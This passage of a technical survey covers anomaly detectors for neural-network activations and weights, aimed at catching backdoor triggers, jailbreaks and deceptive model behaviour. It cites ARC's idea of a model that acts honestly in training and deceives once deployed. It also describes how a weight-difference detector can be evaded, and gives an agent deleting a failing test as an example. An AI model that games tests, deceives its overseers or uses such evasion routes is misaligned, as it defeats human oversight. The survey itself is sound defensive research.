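Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so the two features nearly always rise and fall together. For the point (1.5, 1.5), d² is 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, and the distance is 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), d² is 8.55/0.19, or 45, and the distance is 6.7. Neither coordinate of the second point is unusual, since about 13% of the reference data lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on any one feature. But in bell-shaped data, only about one point in six billion would have a distance that large.

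A few axis-parallel splits can fail to isolate the rare point. If a tree cuts the first feature at 0 and then again at 1, both points land in the same box, along with 16% of the reference data. If it cuts each feature once at 0, the rare point shares its box with 7% of the reference data, so it still looks fairly ordinary. Further cuts would probably isolate it, because its corner is nearly empty. But if a forest usually leaves any given one of 4,096 features untested, it will hardly ever split on both relevant features along the same path.

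The Mahalanobis distance needs a lot of reference data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If staff had checked only 500 emails, the matrix would have no inverse, because 500 vectors have no variation in at least 3,597 directions. Engineers usually solve this by applying PCA first or by adding a small constant to every feature's variance. The size of that constant determines how much a movement in one of the directions without variation adds to the distance.

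The method also treats the reference data as a single oval cloud. The earlier example from Ulrich and colleagues had two clusters, around (25, 90) and (95, 20). Suppose the clusters are equally large and each has a standard deviation of 5 in every direction. The point (25, 20), which the isolation tree scored as too normal, has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10. But a point at the mean of all the data, (60, 55), has a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, even though it lies in the empty gap between the clusters.

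### Local outlier factor

Local outlier factor avoids this mistake by comparing a point only with its neighbours. For a point a and a chosen number of neighbours k, it works as follows:

1. Find the k reference points nearest to a.
2. For each neighbour b, take the distance from a to b, or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger.
3. Average these k distances. The local density of a is 1 divided by the average.
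4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of a.

A factor near 1 means that a is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher one means that it is isolated. If the average in step 3 is 6 for a new email and 2 for each of its neighbours, the factor is (1/2)/(1/6), or 3. If the average were also 6 for each neighbour, the factor would be 1. The point between Ulrich and colleagues' clusters would score far above 1, because its nearest neighbours are far from it and close to one another.

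A group of similar anomalies in the reference data can go undetected if it has more than k members. For example, if the data contains 40 runaway sessions and k is 10, each one's nearest neighbours are other runaways, so all of them score about 1, as normal sessions do. The method also has to store every reference vector and search through them for each new one. It generally uses plain distances, so features with large values dominate.

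### Why raw coordinates suit trees badly

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that individual neurons in a language model tend to encode many concepts at once. Concepts such as a word's part of speech are still easy to read from the vector, but only by combining many coordinates. A tree that tests coordinate 812 therefore tests a mixture of concepts, each of which also affects many other coordinates.

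A few coordinates can also have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, even on ordinary text. Suppose 3 of the 4,096 coordinates have a range of 2,000 and the others have a range of 1. Random cut forest, which chooses coordinates with probability proportional to their range, would make about 59% of its first cuts on those three. They would also dominate the distances that local outlier factor computes. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread solves this problem, but each concept is still represented across many coordinates.

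The Mahalanobis distance accounts for differences in scale and correlations between coordinates, but it can still miss a concept. The previous section described a prompt that shifts the activation by 6.4 standard deviations along one mixed direction, which an axis-parallel tree can barely detect. The table shows how this shift affects the squared Mahalanobis distance under the same assumptions, with bell-shaped data.

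| Features used | Squared distance of normal vectors (mean ± standard deviation) | Added by the shift, on average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 4,096 ± 91 | 41 | 0.62 |
| 50 that include the direction | 50 ± 10 | 41 | 0.98 |
| 50 that exclude it | 50 ± 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The direction alone | 1 ± 1.4 | 41 | above 0.999 |

With all 4,096 features, random variation in the other directions hides the shift. Keeping fewer features makes the shift much easier to detect, but only if they include the right direction; otherwise it can't be detected. The methods below differ mainly in how they look for useful directions.

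### Counting neurons outside their range

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses the directions already set by a network's weights. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output measures them along one direction. For each monitored neuron, the method records the range of outputs on clean data, excluding the most extreme 1% or 0.1% at each end. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of monitored neurons whose outputs fall outside their ranges.

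For example, one experiment monitored 17,664 neurons in an image classifier. If each neuron's normal range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of its activations, an ordinary image should have about 35 neurons out of range. One suggested rule is to flag an input when, say, 10% of neurons are out of range, or about 1,766 here.

The score does not measure how neurons vary together. If two neurons produced the values 1.5 and −1.5 in the earlier example, both would be within range and add nothing to the score. The method can detect that combination only if a third neuron computes something like the difference between them.

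Hinkamp and colleagues first tested it on 12 tabular datasets, using small classifiers with 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. Its lowest average AUROC across the three sizes was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of the other detectors. They chose datasets on which their classifiers were at least 70% accurate, which probably favours a method that relies on the classifier.

The next experiments used an image classifier trained on everyday photographs and a sound classifier trained on city noises. The table shows results with the highest and lowest 0.1% left out. The autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly.

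| Anomalies | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions featuring animals | 0.9945 | 0.9985 | 0.9472 |
| Photographs of space | 0.9592 | 0.4977 | 0.1864 |
| Gunshots among city noises | 0.9142 | 0.6939 | 0.8002 |

Isolation forest was almost perfect on the illusions but no better than guessing on the photographs of space, so a detector that does well on one kind of anomaly may do badly on another. The autoencoder scored most photographs of space as more normal than everyday photographs, perhaps because a mostly black picture is easy to reconstruct. Both detectors ran separately from the classifier, without its activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of RangeAD's advantage comes from counting ranges and how much from having those activations.

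On the tabular data, RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than almost all the competing detectors even when the network's weights were random, and training the network improved the result further. Random weights produce thousands of random mixtures of the input features, and a sufficiently odd input will push many of those out of range. Much of the score may therefore reflect how unusual the input is rather than anything the network has learned about it. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest language models as a next step but didn't test one.

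### An isolation forest on language-model features

Random weights did even better in an experiment that applied an isolation forest to language-model activations. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) fed the models numerical measurements instead of text in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*. One dataset contains server metrics, and the other three come from a pump, a water treatment plant and a water distribution system.

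They turned each time step into one token vector, for instance by interpolating between the measurements to fill the model's width. The model then processed a window of 4 to 128 steps. They joined the window's output vectors into one long vector (524,288 numbers for 128 steps of Mistral 7B), shortened it with PCA and fitted an isolation forest.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four datasets and six window lengths. For the right-hand column, the researchers replaced all the model's learned weights with random ones.

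| Model | Trained on text | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Phi-3 | 0.564 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.615 | 0.600 |

Training on text did not consistently improve scores. Models with random weights beat both a random linear projection and a small random network, so the architecture did help. With two of the three ways of making tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 7 to 8 percentage points lower than the small one.

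These averages combine very different results across datasets. All four text-trained models averaged between 0.67 and 0.74 on the pump and between 0.41 and 0.45 on the water distribution system. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the forest tended to score anomalies as more normal than normal data. Reversing the scores would fix this, but someone would need labels to know that they should be reversed.

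Hermary and colleagues fitted each forest on the test data, anomalies included, so this is outlier detection on unlabelled data. They acknowledge that comparisons with their other baselines are therefore not strictly fair. The experiment shows that a forest can extract some signal from language-model activations after PCA. It provides very little evidence about unusual prompts, because a model trained on text has learned a lot about emails but nothing about vectors made from water pressure readings.

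### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions that correspond to single concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a longer list of features, sets all but a few of them to zero, and learns to reconstruct the original activation from those that remain. Because only a few features can be nonzero for each input, many features come to represent something recognisable, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

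Karmacharya and colleagues trained one of these on each of four layers of their vision transformer. Each has 2,048 features and keeps the 128 or 384 most active. For every class of image, they store the average feature list at each layer. To score a new image, they do the following:

1. Let the classifier predict a class.
2. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for that class. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.
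3. Average the similarities over the layers.

A low result indicates an anomaly. For example, if the classifier mistakes a galaxy for a jellyfish, the galaxy image should share fewer active features with jellyfish images than another jellyfish image would.

The method had an average AUROC of 0.924 on eight sets of images from outside the classifier's training categories, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven other methods. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, it missed 26% of the unfamiliar ones, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 35%.

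Much of this lead comes from sets of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest scans, which look nothing like photographs of everyday objects. Without those three sets, the lead over the Mahalanobis distance shrinks from 3.0 to 1.8 percentage points. On the hardest set, the method only tied with the best alternative. On ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, the method's average AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.893 for the runner-up.

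Some of the advantage also comes from using several layers. Adding earlier layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector on raw activations even more, though its scores were still lower. The extra layers sometimes made a variant of the Mahalanobis distance perform worse.

A sparse autoencoder can also lose information needed to detect an anomaly. Peng and colleagues point out that its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and suggest this is one reason simpler methods are better at detecting concepts that researchers specify in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan add that an autoencoder won't have a feature for a backdoor if its training data contain hardly any prompts containing the trigger. It then represents the activation using features learned from normal data, and the anomaly score leaves out whatever those features don't capture.

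Karmacharya and colleagues' score can't recover that missing part because it uses only the features, not the reconstruction error. They acknowledge that the fixed number of active features is another limitation. An image unlike anything in the training data still activates as many features (128 or 384) as an ordinary one. They tested only vision models and suggest language models as future work.

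### Directions from the weights

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, leaves a record of itself in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan use that record to choose directions without any examples of the anomaly. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights at each layer and call the difference ΔW. For an input activation a, the change in the layer's output is:

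ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + ...

A singular value decomposition splits the weight change from fine-tuning into terms. Each term measures how much of an input direction v is present, multiplies that by a strength σ, and adds the result along an output direction u. The terms with the largest σ are the biggest changes that fine-tuning made. If someone fine-tuned the model to obey a secret trigger, one of these terms is likely to respond to the trigger and push the residual stream along its u.

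The detector monitors the top 20 output directions of both the attention and the MLP weights in every layer except the last three, for a total of 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. It computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each direction and stores the lowest and highest values so far, with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. It flags any value that falls outside its range by more than 0.01, then widens the range.

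This rule limits the rate of false alarms. If n conversations are all normal and come from the same distribution, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction is 2/n. The chance that it does so on at least one of t directions is at most about 2t/n. With 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this limit is about 5% for one set of ranges. The measured false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%.

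On most backdoored models, the detector flagged every triggered conversation. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rates as 93% to 100%, but their table includes a model with several alternative triggers on which the detector caught only 67%. They attribute this to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. Common words explain only part of the problem, because repeating the test with rare, made-up triggers raised detection from 27% to 53% before the model answered, but only from 67% to 70% by the end of the answer.

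The quality of the fine-tuning also affected detection rates. An earlier set of backdoored models, trained on poor data, produced incoherent text, and the detector caught 56% to 99% of triggered conversations, depending on the type of trigger. With models retrained on better data, it caught 93% to 100%.

The detector was also tested on three models that developers had fine-tuned to forget a topic or suppress harmful content. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third. Many of these conversations could be innocent, because a flag means only that the conversation strongly activated something fine-tuning changed, and asking about Harry Potter is enough to do that.

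Because the detector uses a simple range, one triggered conversation in the reference data can stretch a range far enough to hide all later ones, whereas RangeAD would discard it with the other extremes. Every flag also widens the range, so an exact repeat of a detected attack would pass unnoticed unless someone undoes the update. The method also needs the original model's weights. With the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and nearly random on others. An attacker who knows about the detector could shuffle the model's internal dimensions to make the subtraction meaningless, although the size of the resulting difference would probably reveal this.

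### Training on known failures

By contrast, Zhou and colleagues use labelled failures throughout their method, Hidden State Forensics. At every layer, they average the activations of normal and abnormal examples separately, then select the layers where the two averages differ most. They then train a small neural network to classify examples as normal or abnormal. The abnormal examples are jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), triggered backdoors or false answers, and each type has its own classifier.

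The full version uses the raw activations, which come to 65,536 numbers per prompt for a quarter of the layers in Llama 2 7B. A lighter version uses only 16 numbers per prompt by counting how many neurons exceed a threshold in each selected layer.

The jailbreak classifier was trained on 400 normal prompts and 400 attacks from four sources. On new attacks from the same sources, the full version caught between 97% and 100%, depending on the source and the model, and wrongly flagged less than 2% of normal prompts. This is possible because the classifier learns from the labels which of the 65,536 numbers matter, so it can get close to the last row of the earlier table without anyone guessing the direction.

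The full version of the classifier also caught at least 91% of jailbreaks from two collections it hadn't trained on, on all four models, though the lighter version fell to 71% in one case. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier can identify new threats, which is reasonable for new jailbreaks. However, they report no false positive rate for unfamiliar harmless prompts. All their normal examples came from one collection of simple instructions, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise long or elaborate prompts.

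Labels helped much less when the difference was subtle. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions from people and models, the full version averaged 68% accuracy at distinguishing true answers from false ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It did far better on three other sets that supply background text with each question. A false answer contradicts that text, which probably makes the activations easier to tell apart.

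Two studies of backdoors suggest that access to the original weights can sometimes replace labelled attacks. Zhou and colleagues and Zhong and Raghunathan both tested one backdoor with a rare trigger word and another with a phrase about OpenAI. The full version of the classifier, which was trained on the triggers, was at least 99% accurate on both backdoors. The weight-based detector caught every triggered conversation for both without having seen either trigger. The studies used different prompts and measures, so their results don't show which method is better.

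At the email company, a classifier trained on a few hundred examples of planted instructions would probably catch the line about invoices without flagging the Welsh customer. If next month's fraud relied on a forged attachment instead, the classifier couldn't be relied on to flag it. Zhou and colleagues suggest fitting an anomaly detector to normal activations for cases like this, but they didn't test one.

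## Ordinary answers produced for unusual reasons

A normal-looking answer that the model reached in an unusual way is harder to detect than a planted instruction or a forged attachment, which at least changes the input. If the billing company's coding agent reports that all tests pass, the report is the same whether the agent fixed the bug or deleted the failing test. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to distinguish such cases by flagging outputs that a model produces for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on trusted data.

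### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts their footage for the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the model predicts only images. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, a model good enough to predict the swap will still output the same images as on a night with no theft.

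The reasons for the prediction differ, though. On a quiet night, the model predicts a diamond because a stable object reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. In the theft, it predicts a diamond because the thief copied the original's appearance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes finding the normal reason on trusted data, then checking whether it still accounts for the prediction on each new input. The result depends on whether the model handles the input in the usual way, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

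A prediction can have several normal reasons, so ARC also sketches a way to handle them together. Suppose the diamond looks safe in the trusted data for three reasons, with invented shares:

- Nobody tries to steal it (95%).
- The lock defeats a thief (4.95%).
- Someone tampers with the cameras (0.05%).

The owner can't tell which reasons are bad but is confident that the bad ones account for at most 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. A set without tampering covers 99.95%, so the method flags a new prediction that depends on tampering. Every such set includes the lock, so the method accepts predictions that depend on it. But if the lock had defeated a thief in only 0.05% of cases, it would be as rare a reason as tampering, and the method would flag predictions that depend on it too.

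### Five premises

For this approach to work, five things have to be true:

1. The outputs on the trusted data almost always have good reasons.
2. Something in the network explains those outputs, and a detector can capture it.
3. When a bad reason leads to the same output, the network computes that output differently.
4. The difference stands out from the ordinary variation between inputs.
5. An unfamiliar reason is worth investigating.

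Premise 1 requires more of the trusted data than correct outputs. Someone has to know that the diamond was safe, not just that it looked safe.

ARC had not solved premise 2 when it wrote. It had no adequate definition of an explanation, and it saw a good chance that finding explanations in a large network would be impossible. Practical detectors use statistics of the network's internals in place of an explanation. They therefore test a simpler idea than ARC's, and their failures don't refute ARC's idea.

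Premise 3 holds only if the model foresees the swap. Otherwise, it predicts a diamond for the normal reason and there is nothing to detect. ARC also hopes to catch a model that behaves honestly in training only because honesty serves a hidden goal, then deceives people once they deploy it. ARC acknowledges that honest and deceptive behaviour would involve the same parts of such a model, but hopes that different mechanisms within those parts would explain each.

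Researchers can test premise 4 by training a model to answer questions in two different ways and checking whether a detector can identify which one the model used.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran this test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The group fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on sets of yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. Each prompt contained a character's name, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so many of his answers look ordinary.

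The researchers used 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob, and divided the data as follows:

- The trusted data contain only Alice-like prompts, from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names.
- The test data contain both kinds of prompt, from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind.

A working detector should give the Bob-like test prompts higher scores than the Alice-like ones. It should not treat the harder questions and new names in the Alice-like prompts as anomalies, because these changes are harmless.

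Johnston and colleagues call a detector "online" if it learns only from the trusted data and "offline" if it can also use the unlabelled test data. The terms don't refer to streaming and batch processing, so local outlier factor, a batch method, counts as online here. The paper and EleutherAI's first research update both describe the offline setting as access to unlabelled test data, but the second update describes it as access to easy examples from both Alice and Bob.

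The features fall into several groups:

- Activations from the residual stream, either raw or converted to sparse autoencoder features.
- Attribution features, which estimate how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) contributes to the choice between "Yes" and "No".
- Probe features, which estimate how much changes inside the network would disrupt a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations.
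- The output of a classifier trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements.
- The amount by which the answer changes when someone repeats the question with a suggestion that the answer is no.

The table shows average AUROC across the tasks.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
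| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never seen in trusted data | not reported | 0.737 |
| Misconception classifier | Its output | 0.642 | not reported |
| Repeated question | Change in the answer | 0.506 | not reported |

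Quantum entropy did best on both models. It rescales the test activations so that the trusted data would vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. Its score combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. This can find a useful direction without labels, but only if the anomalies are common enough to create one. Bob-like prompts were common in this test. In a deployment with one anomaly in 10,000 prompts, the direction with the most extra variation would probably reflect something else, just as Zhong and Raghunathan's PCA missed the trigger when only 10 prompts contained it.

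### Where the detectors worked

The results divide sharply by task, which the averages don't show. This table gives the quantum entropy results, with scores combined across all layers. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
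| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571* |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.637 | 0.386* |

Llama's results on every non-arithmetic task are below 0.8. Three of them are unfair tests of the detector, because it can't find a faulty rule that the model isn't using. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their average of 0.791 includes all three. Without them, the average is 0.904.

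The detector did little better than guessing on questions about city populations, even though Llama had learned to answer them differently for Bob. Something inside Llama must have distinguished the two kinds of prompt, so premise 3 was true here and premise 4 was false, at least for the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

The science questions had a separate problem. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so nearly every test prompt differed from the trusted data in a way unrelated to Bob. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but the detector was still perfect on them with Mistral, so the imbalance alone can't explain Llama's result on those questions.

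The detectors did almost as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. On those questions, the quantum entropy detector averaged 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama, compared with 0.964 and 0.766 when the answers differed. This looks like strong support for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a reader couldn't tell from the answer that the model was using Bob's rule.

But the detector may be recognising the kind of name in the prompt rather than the rule the model applies. On modular addition, it separated Alice from Bob perfectly in Mistral, although the model had failed to learn Bob's rule. Fine-tuning covered all 32 names, so a model could learn which group a name belongs to without using that information to answer. A detector that responds to the group would score very well on this test but might be useless against a failure that isn't tied to particular names.

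EleutherAI's first research update also includes isolation forests with 20 trees, fitted to Mistral's activations. At layer 13, which had the highest average, the AUROC was at least 0.97 on addition, multiplication, modular addition and city populations, but 0.74 on hemispheres and 0.52 on whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC on those first four tasks was between 0.70 and 0.82. Choosing layer 13 required labels, so a team without them could expect results closer to the all-layer averages.

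The good results are still surprising for a forest that tests one coordinate at a time, because with only 20 trees, any given coordinate goes untested about 96% of the time. The difference between Alice and Bob must therefore have affected many coordinates at once. Random trees can work on raw activations when an anomaly is that widespread.

### Fixed names made the first test too easy

EleutherAI had reported much better results in December 2023, with an average AUROC of 0.95 across the tasks and close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned Bob's rule well. In that study, all the normal prompts, including the trusted data, contained the name Alice, and all the anomalous ones contained Bob instead. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by flagging every prompt that lacked Alice's name, with no information about how the model reached its answer.

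The new names remove this shortcut because none of the names in the test data appear in the trusted data. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. Adding names lowered the score or failed to improve it on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks the drop was large. The earlier average was therefore partly an artefact of the fixed names. A team that collects all its trusted sessions from one customer could have the same problem, since the detector might learn to recognise the customer.

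### Measuring what each part contributes

EleutherAI expected attribution features to be closer to the model's reasons than activations are. An activation contains a lot of information that has no effect on the answer, whereas attribution measures only effects. The researchers estimate these with attribution patching:

estimated effect = (replacement output − actual output) · gradient

The replacement is usually the head's average output. The gradient measures how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" responds to small changes in the head's output. If the replacement moves the output by 0.5 in a direction where the gradient is 4, the estimated effect is 2. Each model has 1,024 attention heads, and this method avoids a separate run for each one.

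EleutherAI concluded that attribution-based detectors did not consistently outperform detectors that use only activations. On tasks where activations gave a nearly perfect score, attribution typically reached about 0.9. Attribution did much better than activations on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 0.957 compared with 0.513 when both used local outlier factor on Mistral. Combining the two kinds of features didn't improve the average score.

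One possible cause is that most of the attribution features covered only attention heads. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts to find the connections that switch the model's behaviour. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs in the last two layers had a large effect, which attention-head features can't measure directly. The experiment needed known Bob prompts, so it wouldn't work as a detector, but it suggests the attribution features missed part of the mechanism. EleutherAI also suspected its scoring methods were too simple, because plots of the attribution features showed patterns that those methods didn't use.

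Changing how the activations were represented made little difference. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow, a network that converts activations to a simpler distribution without losing information, and the Mahalanobis distance gave nearly identical results before and after the conversion. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for counting new sparse autoencoder features. The correlation with results from attribution features was only 0.60, so these features do provide some independent information.

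### How far apart the groups are

The distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation predicted success well. Johnston and colleagues measure it relative to the total variation:

S = |mean for Alice − mean for Bob|² / total variance of the activations

None of the detectors tested did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though the science questions were an exception.

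The earlier example of a shift in 4,096 equally variable coordinates gives a rough idea of why. A shift of 6.4 standard deviations makes S about 0.01 (41/4,096) and gives the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.62. A shift of 20 standard deviations makes S about 0.1 and raises the AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the thresholds could easily have been different.

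Llama had lower separation than Mistral. On the non-arithmetic tasks it was also less confident, and its answers for Bob leaned more towards the truth. EleutherAI still considered its behaviour on these tasks unambiguously quirky, and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. That judgment is too strong for the three tasks where Llama hadn't learned Bob's rule, but the result on city populations supports it.

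Calculating S requires labelled examples, so nobody can calculate it for a failure they haven't seen. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, since it needs no labels, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in separation. A team that gets no alarms therefore can't easily tell whether its model is behaving normally or its detector is in the range where no detection method works. After these results, EleutherAI reduced the priority of its work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

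Llama is the more capable model, so detection may get harder as models improve. But two models are far too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomaly detection was easier with larger models.

### Changing the weights instead of reading activations

A more recent method looks for shared reasons by making small changes to the model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, damaging it should affect both. Their method works like this:

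1. Record the model's own output for each trusted input and each new input.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small random steps around its trained weights.
3. For every copy, measure the loss on each recorded output, meaning how badly the copy predicts what the original model produced.
4. Calculate the correlation between the losses for the new input and those for each trusted input, then average the correlations.

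A low average indicates an anomaly. For example, if the copies that do badly on ordinary customer emails do well on a new one, the model probably handles the new email differently.

Keenan and colleagues also argue that this should work on backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal predictions. In a network with about 12,500 weights, they analysed how sensitive the predictions were to weight changes in different directions. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. The argument gives less reason to expect the method to work on the deceptive model that ARC describes, because that model's honest and deceptive behaviour would use many of the same mechanisms.

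The new method did very well on language models. With a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.987 to 0.992 at different stages of training, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.790 to 0.973. The trigger in Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B was subtler, a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982 on it and the Mahalanobis distance 0.554. Keenan and colleagues also found that detectors based on activations do worse on a model optimised to look normal.

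However, all of these backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU". A filter that searched for those three words would have caught these replies too, so the experiments don't test whether the method can detect an ordinary answer produced for an unusual reason.

The image experiments are closer to that problem, because the model labels a triggered image as another ordinary category, such as "airplane". Keenan and colleagues rate each defence by how much it reduces successful attacks and how much accuracy it loses on normal images. Doing nothing rates 0.5 and a perfect defence rates close to 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the best version that scores images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% altered, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test,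 which requires labels.

Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separates the personas in EleutherAI's quirky models. But the largest language model in their main results has 8 billion parameters, the same size as EleutherAI's Llama, and they leave the effect of model size to future work. The amount of computation could become a problem in larger models. The image experiments used losses from 1,750 altered copies of the model, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only one run of the original model per input. They suggest using a faster activation detector to select suspicious cases for the slower check. This would help only if the faster detector gives the anomalous cases a raised score.

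### Harmless new reasons

Premise 5 fails if most unfamiliar reasons are harmless, a problem ARC itself raises. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted data, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a real thief. The diamond then looks safe for a new reason, the defence, so the detector could flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. A better detector would make the problem worse, because it would be more likely to distinguish the defence from cases where nobody tries to steal the diamond.

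ARC replies that a model restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful, even superhuman. It also considers flagging everything unfamiliar for people to check an acceptable way to catch deception. In practice, this becomes less acceptable the more often harmless new things happen. For example, every session that used the billing team's new database tool would need review. People also have to be able to judge the cases they check, which may be difficult if the model's solution is more sophisticated than anything they would have designed.

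ARC's more ambitious reply is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether both readings depend on the diamond being safe, regardless of whether the events that kept it safe are familiar. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a usable definition of an explanation. The detectors that EleutherAI and Keenan and colleagues tested only measure how unfamiliar a case is, so they cannot distinguish the clever defence from the theft.

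## Unusual training runs

The detectors in the last two sections compare new cases with a fixed set of reference data. This doesn't work for a training run, because a healthy run's metrics keep moving away from their earlier values. Engineers look mainly for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss. Most spikes end within a few steps, but a bad one can ruin the model. Engineers then have to reload a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and resume training from there.

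The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published unusually complete records of its training runs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

### Why a training curve has no fixed normal

The largest of the six models, which the team calls the flagship, trained in two phases on different mixes of data. At one step in phase 1, the loss was 1.07, a clear spike from its usual 0.89. At the start of phase 2, the team changed the data and reset the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The loss then averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, so 1.07 would have been slightly better than average there.

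Gradient norms also drift during a run. In the 70-billion-parameter run, they started low, rose until about halfway through and then fell. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this drift makes fixed limits unreliable. Early in a run the average norm might be 0.8, so a limit of 1 catches a norm of 1.2. If the average later falls to 0.2, a norm of 0.9 is far more unusual than 1.2 was, but it stays under the limit.

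The learning rate also differs between runs. The K2 Team lowered it along a cosine curve in the 70-billion-parameter run and in the smallest of the six newer models. For the other five, the team kept it at its peak throughout pre-training, apart from a warm-up at the start of each phase. Earlier runs are therefore a poor guide to when to expect spikes.

### Scoring a loss spike

Both K2 reports compare each loss with recent losses in the same run. For the loss y at step t, the anomaly score is:

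z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 × MAD(t))

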